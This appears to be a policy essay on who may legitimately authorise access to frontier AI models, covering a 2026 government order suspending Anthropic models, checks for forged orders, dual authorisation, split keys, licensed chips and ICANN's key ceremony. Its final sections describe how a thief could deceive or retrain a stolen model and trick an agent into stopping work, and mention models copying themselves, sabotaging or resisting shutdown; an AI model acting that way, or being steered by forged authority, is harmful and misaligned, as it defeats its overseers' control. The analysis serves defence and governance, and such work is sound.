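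How well Anthropic's partner list does on these tests depends on who is counted. The partners agreed to the terms and found a great many software flaws, so the list does well on consent and results if only the partners count. But the public had no say and can't check why one company got access and another didn't. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company would answer much of this complaint without requiring a vote.

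Participation and the all-affected principle are both based on the idea that people should have a say, but they lead to different conclusions about the June letter. An elected president's administration sent it, so American voters had some indirect control, while foreign users had none. Whether foreign users' lack of control matters depends on whether a government owes justification only to its own people. An indirect say for Americans may be enough for an ordinary export of jet engines, but it seems less adequate when the government withdraws a service that foreign hospitals already use for their defence.

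A court order does best overall, mainly because the judge follows public rules, hears both sides and has no personal use for the model. It is weakest at giving outsiders a say, because they are not parties to the case. If a judge let someone from a safety institute address the court, the order would do reasonably well on every test.

The disputed election is a harder case. Simmons allows that a legitimate state can have an illegitimate government, so fraud would undermine the president's authority without freeing everyone from the country's laws. Neither half the country's anger nor her success in taking office shows whether there was fraud. On Raz's test, her authority can also vary from one order to the next. If she told hospitals to install an urgent security update, they would have good reason to do it whoever had won.

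US courts have long upheld many routine acts of officials whose appointments were defective, so that the public can rely on those acts. But giving an official whose appointment is disputed sole access to a frontier model is not routine. It could help her stay in power before the courts decide whether she is entitled to it, which is the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. The developer should keep the model where it is and ask for a ruling. It may have to decide whether to treat her as legitimate before a court rules, as may a model whose developer has written tests of legitimacy into its guidance.

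The tests disagree so often that requiring every decision to pass all of them would be too strict. Scharpf suggests a better approach when he argues that a policy needs stronger justification the more it interferes with people's important interests. A customer who wants ordinary query access needs little more than the developer's agreement. An army that wants a full copy of the weights should have authority from an elected legislature, published limits on use, independent review and some hearing for the people a leak would harm. If it can't meet all of these requirements, it should instead get a form of access that can be withdrawn.

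### What an emergency can excuse

Officials sometimes have to act before they can consult anyone. Buchanan and Keohane accept that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution can fail one or two of their standards and still be legitimate. This might be so if there is no feasible alternative to it, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and will to correct its failure.

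The June letter arguably met these conditions on its first night, but less well each day after that, once Commerce had time to narrow it or exempt allied hospitals. The Center for American Progress, despite its hostility to the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". It objects more to the secrecy, the lack of safeguards, and the administration's record of punishing its enemies.

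An official who declares an emergency usually gains power, which gives people who want power a reason to declare one. An emergency order should therefore expire after a short fixed period unless somebody else renews it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would preserve most of the speed of emergency action. Commerce could still have acted within 90 minutes in June, but it would have had to justify its action to a judge within days.

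An emergency is a much better justification for stopping access than for taking it. A developer can quickly reverse a suspension, as Anthropic did with Fable, so customers lose some time and money if the suspension was a mistake. If the government had demanded the weights, it could have kept a copy after the emergency. An army that urgently needs a model can ask for priority on the developer's servers, and would rarely need the weights themselves.

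### What expertise can excuse

Developers and security agencies often know more about a model than anyone who might vote on it. For Raz, this expertise supports their claim to authority but is not enough, because his dependence condition also requires them to decide for the reasons that apply to the people they direct. A developer that rejects an evaluator to avoid embarrassment is not exercising authority on the public's behalf, however skilled its engineers are.

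Experts tend to claim authority over more questions than their expertise covers. The National Security Agency can judge whether a model will find flaws in a bank's software, but it has no special knowledge of whether American banks should get protection six weeks before French ones, which is a question about fairness between countries.

Democracies let experts make important decisions. Scharpf cites independent central banks, which set policy without asking voters. But legislation normally specifies their purposes and the means they may use, and a later majority can reverse their choices or end their independence. The European Commission's scientific panel on AI is similarly based in statute. Anthropic's trusted-partner team has no such mandate, even if it chooses well.

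A developer does not have the right to decide who gets access just because nobody else can. Buchanan and Keohane warn against a related mistake, which they call "duty dumping": assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources to carry it out. If only Anthropic can screen Mythos users this month, it should do so carefully, but the lack of an alternative is a reason to build an independent body that can take over the job and does not entitle Anthropic to keep it.

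### What secrecy can excuse

Secrecy makes every other failure harder to detect. According to Buchanan and Keohane, an institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. The presumption can be wrong, since a secretive institution may be behaving well. But it is often much easier to see that officials refuse to answer questions than to find out what they did.

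Raz reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Kirby quotes him as writing in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". If people can't find out whether an authority really helps them, they aren't exercising their own judgement when they follow it. Kirby thinks this is inconsistent with Raz's view elsewhere that a government may act on true beliefs about the good that some citizens reject. Even so, the requirement is attractive for AI. An allied institute that has to wait for an American review should be able to tell whether the reviewers are competent and when they will finish.

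Some information should stay secret, such as the tasks the government uses to measure cyberattack skills. The names of some recipients may also need protection, because attackers could target a water company to steal its unusually capable security tool. These reasons don't justify hiding the rules, including those on who may become a trusted partner and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

Someone independent must also be able to inspect what the public cannot see. A judge can read classified evidence in private, and a legislative committee with members from both main parties can inspect a full list of recipients. Either would probably notice if the list included only one party's national committee. The public learns less this way than it would from full disclosure, but the officials who chose the recipients are not the only people who can check the choice.

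## Checking that an authorisation is genuine

A developer may accept that the Commerce Department can restrict its model and still be fooled by someone impersonating the department. In 2021 Apple and Meta reportedly gave customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers and forged emergency requests. Some of the requests came from real police email accounts that the hackers had broken into. Companies often answer such requests without waiting for a court order, because someone could die during a delay. Someone who wanted a copy of a frontier model, or wanted a competitor's model switched off, could exploit urgency in the same way.

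### Five questions to ask in order

Whoever holds the weights or compute can check an authorisation by asking:

1. Is it authentic? The holder calls the issuer on a number it already had, since a forger can put any number in a letter. A digital signature is better. The issuer signs with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
2. Does the issuer have the power it claims? The holder asks which statute or contract clause the issuer relies on, and whether this particular official may use it.
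3. Does it cover this recipient and this form of access? Permission to query a model is not permission to fine-tune it.
4. Is it still in force? It may have expired, or a later order may have replaced it.
5. Who can review it? The holder finds out which judge, board or senior official could overturn the decision, and how quickly.

Doing the checks in this sequence saves effort, because a lawyer doesn't need to review a forged letter. Passing all five shows that the right office issued a valid order, which is a lower standard than legitimacy in the philosophical sense.

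Suppose a bank had asked Anthropic for Fable 5 on 27 June 2026 and attached a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 26 June letter. The letter was real, and Anthropic could have checked the bank's copy against its own, since Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer. Commerce also had the power to relax its own order. But the request would have failed on the third question, because Lutnick had restored access only to Mythos 5 and only for certain partners. After Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, the bank would no longer have needed the letter.

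It is often hardest to work out whom and what an authorisation covers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A company without them can't tell which of its users an order about foreigners covers. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving an outside evaluator the least access that its task requires, and a developer could reasonably apply the same principle to a vague authorisation. If a letter permits an institute to "evaluate" a model but doesn't mention fine-tuning, the developer should ask the issuer before allowing fine-tuning.

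### A phone call and a 90-minute deadline

The law firm HSF Kramer attributes the 90-minute deadline of 12 June to Lutnick's letter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source at Anthropic, reports that the deadline came in a phone call at 1 p.m. instead. The caller told the company to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but gave no details of the threat. The written order came more than four hours later, at 5:21 p.m. according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

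| Question | After the 1 p.m. call | After the evening letter |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic? | Anthropic could call back through officials it knew | Lutnick had signed it, and Commerce could confirm this |
| Power? | Hard to judge without a written legal basis | The letter cited two legal grounds, both open to dispute |
| Scope? | Both models | Both models, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff |
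| In force? | From 2:30 p.m. | Until Commerce changed it, as it did on 26 and 30 June |
| Review? | More senior officials | Commerce or a federal court |

Press reports differed on who had sent the letter. Axios attributed it to the White House, while a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The sender matters for the second question because Congress gave the export powers to Commerce, not to White House staff.

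Anthropic probably had little doubt that the call was real. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, though a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that nobody had previously warned the company of a national security threat. Whichever account is right, a developer that first hears of a threat from an unfamiliar caller would have a harder decision. Criminals can now imitate voices and faces well enough to fool colleagues. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's managers.

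The developer's response should depend on what the caller wants. If the caller wants a model switched off, and a call to a known official confirms the demand, the developer can suspend access while its lawyers work on the second and third questions. If the demand turns out to be unlawful, customers will have lost some hours of service. The developer could also start with a smaller step, such as revoking one customer's access. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had once revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)).

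A caller who wants a copy of the weights within 90 minutes should get nothing until the developer has answered all five questions, since the developer can't take a copy back.

A developer that has prepared can authenticate a demand in ninety minutes. It needs a list of officials and their phone numbers, a lawyer on call, and someone with the authority to act. Anthropic says its chief executive was available 75 minutes after officials asked for him, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that he believes this account. A procedure that required the chief executive's approval could have used up most of the deadline. Agencies could help by giving each developer a public key in advance and signing their orders with the matching private key.

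### What dual authorisation prevents

Dual authorisation means an action needs the approval of at least two separate people or bodies. If one engineer alone can release a model's weights, a thief only has to steal that engineer's password or bribe them. Under dual authorisation, the thief also has to get past a second person, and one person's honest mistake is less likely to cause a leak.

A second approval adds little if both people rely on the same evidence. An engineer and her manager who read the same forged letter may both believe it. A manager who approves 40 requests a day may also stop reading them. The second approval works better if that person checks independently, for example by calling a different official. The two approvers should also have different bosses, so that one executive can't order both to agree. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list of threats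 to AI companies that includes bribes, extortion and "organizationally approved access". The last item suggests that a thief may get in by obtaining a proper approval.

Requiring two people to approve an emergency stop is a bad idea. The US government's general catalogue of security controls advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when protecting the public requires an immediate response. A developer can get most of the benefit of dual authorisation by requiring two people to grant access but letting either of them suspend it. The suspension should lapse after a day or two unless someone else confirms it, because otherwise one angry employee could keep a hospital's security tool offline for weeks.

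### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. SL1 is for amateurs and SL5 for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its measures for controlling access to the weights build up gradually:

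- At SL2, the developer keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other controls, and warns that a thief could still steal a less secure copy kept elsewhere.
- At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations go through security reviews and multiparty authorisation, and staff monitor them.
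- At SL4, the developer logs all physical access and protects its monitoring logs in hardware, so that an intruder can't easily erase the evidence.
- At SL5, nobody enters the site without supervision, and the network that stores the weights has no connection to the outside world.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights are secure only if the company cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks better software would ease the problem, since a researcher who can run experiments but can't copy the weights is much less of a risk. This seems right, and it applies equally to outside evaluators.

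*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It divides staff into five sensitivity levels, and the most trusted are "custodians" of the weights. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. Ideally, software or cryptography enforces this rule. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers, needs a custodian as an escort, and the company logs what they do.

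The draft also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 230 days.

A thief with a valid approval would still have to wait most of a year. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the actual limit, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work without ruining legitimate uses.

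Under these rules, no customer could query a model inside the SL5 network over the internet, because the network has no external connections. An evaluator could visit, but would have to submit all code for testing and signing before it ran near the weights. That would make it hard to improvise white-box experiments, which often depend on trying something, seeing the result and changing the code. The draft is mainly for models that a company uses internally to automate its research, and the public may have the strongest interest in independent tests of those models.

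### What developers have adopted

Nobody appears to have implemented the SL5 draft in full. It is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but say that this doesn't imply endorsement. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible.

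Developers have adopted some of the more modest measures. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its systems. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal system that can require several approvals for sensitive access, including access to weights, and can set that access to expire. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. In a later report on protecting research ideas, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures needed at lower levels.

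Who holds the weights also depends on business agreements. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its most capable models only with Microsoft, VentureBeat reported. Two approvers at OpenAI would not have controlled Microsoft's copy, so a dual authorisation rule needs to bind every company that holds a copy.

### Splitting control among several bodies

Dual authorisation inside a company doesn't help if the company as a whole makes a bad decision. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and split the key among several organisations, such as an evaluator, a court-appointed trustee and an allied safety institute.

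The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key in 1979. Suppose any two of three organisations should be able to recover it. A computer draws a graph and marks the key as a height on the vertical axis. It then draws a straight line through that height with a random slope, and gives each organisation a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing, because lines run through it from every possible height. If *k* organisations have to cooperate, the computer replaces the line with the curve

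f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random. It takes *k* points to determine the curve. (Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a point doesn't even narrow down the possibilities.)

Requiring more organisations to agree makes the key harder to misuse but also makes its use easier to block. In the table, each keyholder is assumed to have a 10% chance of being unreachable and a 5% chance of taking a bribe, independently of the others.

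| Who must approve | Chance that too few are reachable | Chance that enough take bribes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any three of seven | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Any five of seven | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| All seven | 52% | Practically zero |

Real keyholders are not independent, especially if they are governments. In a diplomatic crisis several may refuse at once, and refusals are harder to resolve than keyholders who cannot be reached. Under a three-of-seven rule, three keyholders can grant access and it takes five to block it, while under a five-of-seven rule any three can block it. The threshold therefore determines which groups of keyholders have a joint veto. A government can also order keyholders in its own territory to cooperate. If three of the seven were in the United States, the US government might be able to compel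 a release by itself under a three-of-seven rule.

Deadlock among keyholders does the most damage when they need to withdraw access, because a dangerous use can continue while they disagree, whereas deadlock over granting access only makes an institute wait. The parties could avoid this by granting access for a fixed period and requiring a new approval to extend it, so that access ends if the keyholders can't agree.

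A split key also stops protecting the weights once the organisations have used it. The computer that runs the model has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. This is one reason some researchers want to build the approval rule into the chips.

### Chips that need several approvals

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined "offline licensing", under which a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence. Later proposals would let several governments or companies issue the licences jointly. A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

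1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secure processor that stores the public keys of the approving bodies and a counter that nobody can turn back.
2. A company applies for permission to do a certain amount of computing on certain chips.
3. Each body examines the application and signs it or refuses.
4. The chip verifies the signatures, checks that there are enough of them and that nobody has used the same licence before, and starts work.
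5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another licence.

The approving bodies could withdraw approval during a long training run by declining to renew the licence, without sending anyone to the building. But neither the chip nor a cloud operator can detect what a model is for, so the bodies would need other evidence, such as inspections or test results.

The cryptography is mature, since banks and cryptocurrency companies already use joint signatures to protect money. The hardware is much less ready. A chip's owner keeps it in a locked building for years and could try to pry it open or change its software. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. They also warn that manufacturers must design security features into a chip before production, which takes years. Millions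 of existing chips would keep working without anyone's approval, so even a perfect design would leave a large unlicensed supply for some time.

If the scheme did work, someone who stole enough signing keys could stop a country's data centres, and the approving bodies might threaten a stoppage to extract trade concessions. Countries that already worry about the US government switching off a model would not welcome chips that several governments could switch off, unless they held enough keys to protect themselves.

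### The internet's root key

A small system for sharing control of a cryptographic key has worked in public since 2010. It protects the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with a translation, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, in California and Virginia.

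About four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries hold a ceremony to use it:

1. ICANN staff and the volunteers enter a secure room through several locked doors. Different members of staff open the two safes, one of which contains the signing device and the other the smartcards that activate it.
2. The volunteers unlock the boxes that contain their smartcards. Each site has seven such volunteers, and the device needs cards from at least three.
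3. Staff start a laptop that has no hard disk or network connection. Those present check that the request to be signed matches what the operator of the root sent.
4. The device signs the keys that the operator will use over the following months. The root key itself never leaves the device.
5. Staff return everything to the safes in sealed bags. ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the records.

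ICANN has also had to deal with unavailable people and equipment. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. Two months later the pandemic kept most volunteers at home. Some of them posted their box keys to ICANN, a few staff held the ceremony on camera, and the device signed enough keys for nine months instead of three. This reserve of approvals prevented a deadlock, although for one day ICANN's staff had physical control of keys that volunteers normally keep.

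ICANN's key ceremony is a good model for the mechanics of releasing weights, particularly its public records and use of outsiders. It is a worse guide to handling disagreements, because the volunteers check that ICANN is following the procedure and have no say over which websites should exist. The date is also set months ahead. Keyholders for a frontier model would have to decide whether an army or a foreign institute should get it, possibly the same afternoon they are asked.

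### When an AI agent holds the keys

Developers increasingly let AI agents run software and manage accounts, so an AI model may be the first to read a demand for access. An agent with an administrator's login could grant access before any human sees the demand.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how their models should treat claims of authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If another AI agent reports that a human has approved something, Claude should treat this as a report, not as the approval itself, and it should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public rules for its models, ranks instructions by the channel they arrive through. A user who claims to work at OpenAI still has only a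 user's authority, and instructions inside a web page or document have no authority by default.

Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. OpenAI tells its models to refuse to help people who obtained the weights illegitimately or who are bypassing the company's official decisions on training and deployment. Both companies allow a model to refuse openly, but they do not want it to lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

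This guidance is sensible, but it protects only weakly against theft. A thief controls everything the stolen model reads and can tell it that the developer has approved everything. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. An attacker could also stop a hospital's security agent by convincing it that its weights were stolen. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so models built for a particular government customer may follow different rules.

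It would be safer not to give agents the power to release anything important. If an agent receives an email that seems to come from Commerce, it can collect the facts for the first four questions and alert two people. Software permissions should prevent it from sending weights or opening accounts by itself, however convincing the email is.

### Anthropic's test of legitimacy

Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether the people it helps are gaining power legitimately. The constitution lists questions under three headings:

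- Process: are they using methods that people widely recognise as fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, or are they using fraud, coercion or ways around the law?
- Accountability: can courts, elections, a free press or other institutions check their power?
- Transparency: are they acting openly, or do they depend on concealment?

Suppose a general asks Claude to help take control of a data centre, citing a secret decree that no court may review. Even if the decree is authentic, the request is weak on accountability and transparency. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

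But Anthropic wrote the questions, trains the model to apply them, and can change them. When the people responsible for Claude disagree about its safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. So the company sets the standard by which its own model will judge it. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and obscures who really has the power to shape the model, and that publishing the text doesn't fix this. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to Anthropic's comparison of Claude with an experienced professional. People trust a doctor's judgement partly because patients can sue her and a regulator can take away her licence, and nobody can do either to a model.

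Anthropic says it has the final say because current law and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It adds that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. This is a good argument against letting the model choose, but a much weaker one for letting Anthropic write the test alone, because the law could make the company responsible and still give outsiders a part in setting the rules.

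The phrase "official processes" is also hard to apply in practice. If a chief executive ordered a secret release of the weights over the board's objections, Claude would have trouble telling whether this was an official decision. Anthropic could make this easier by naming the people who must approve a release and giving each of them a signing key. If METR or another outside body held one of the required keys, neither Anthropic nor Claude would be the only judge of whether an order was genuine.
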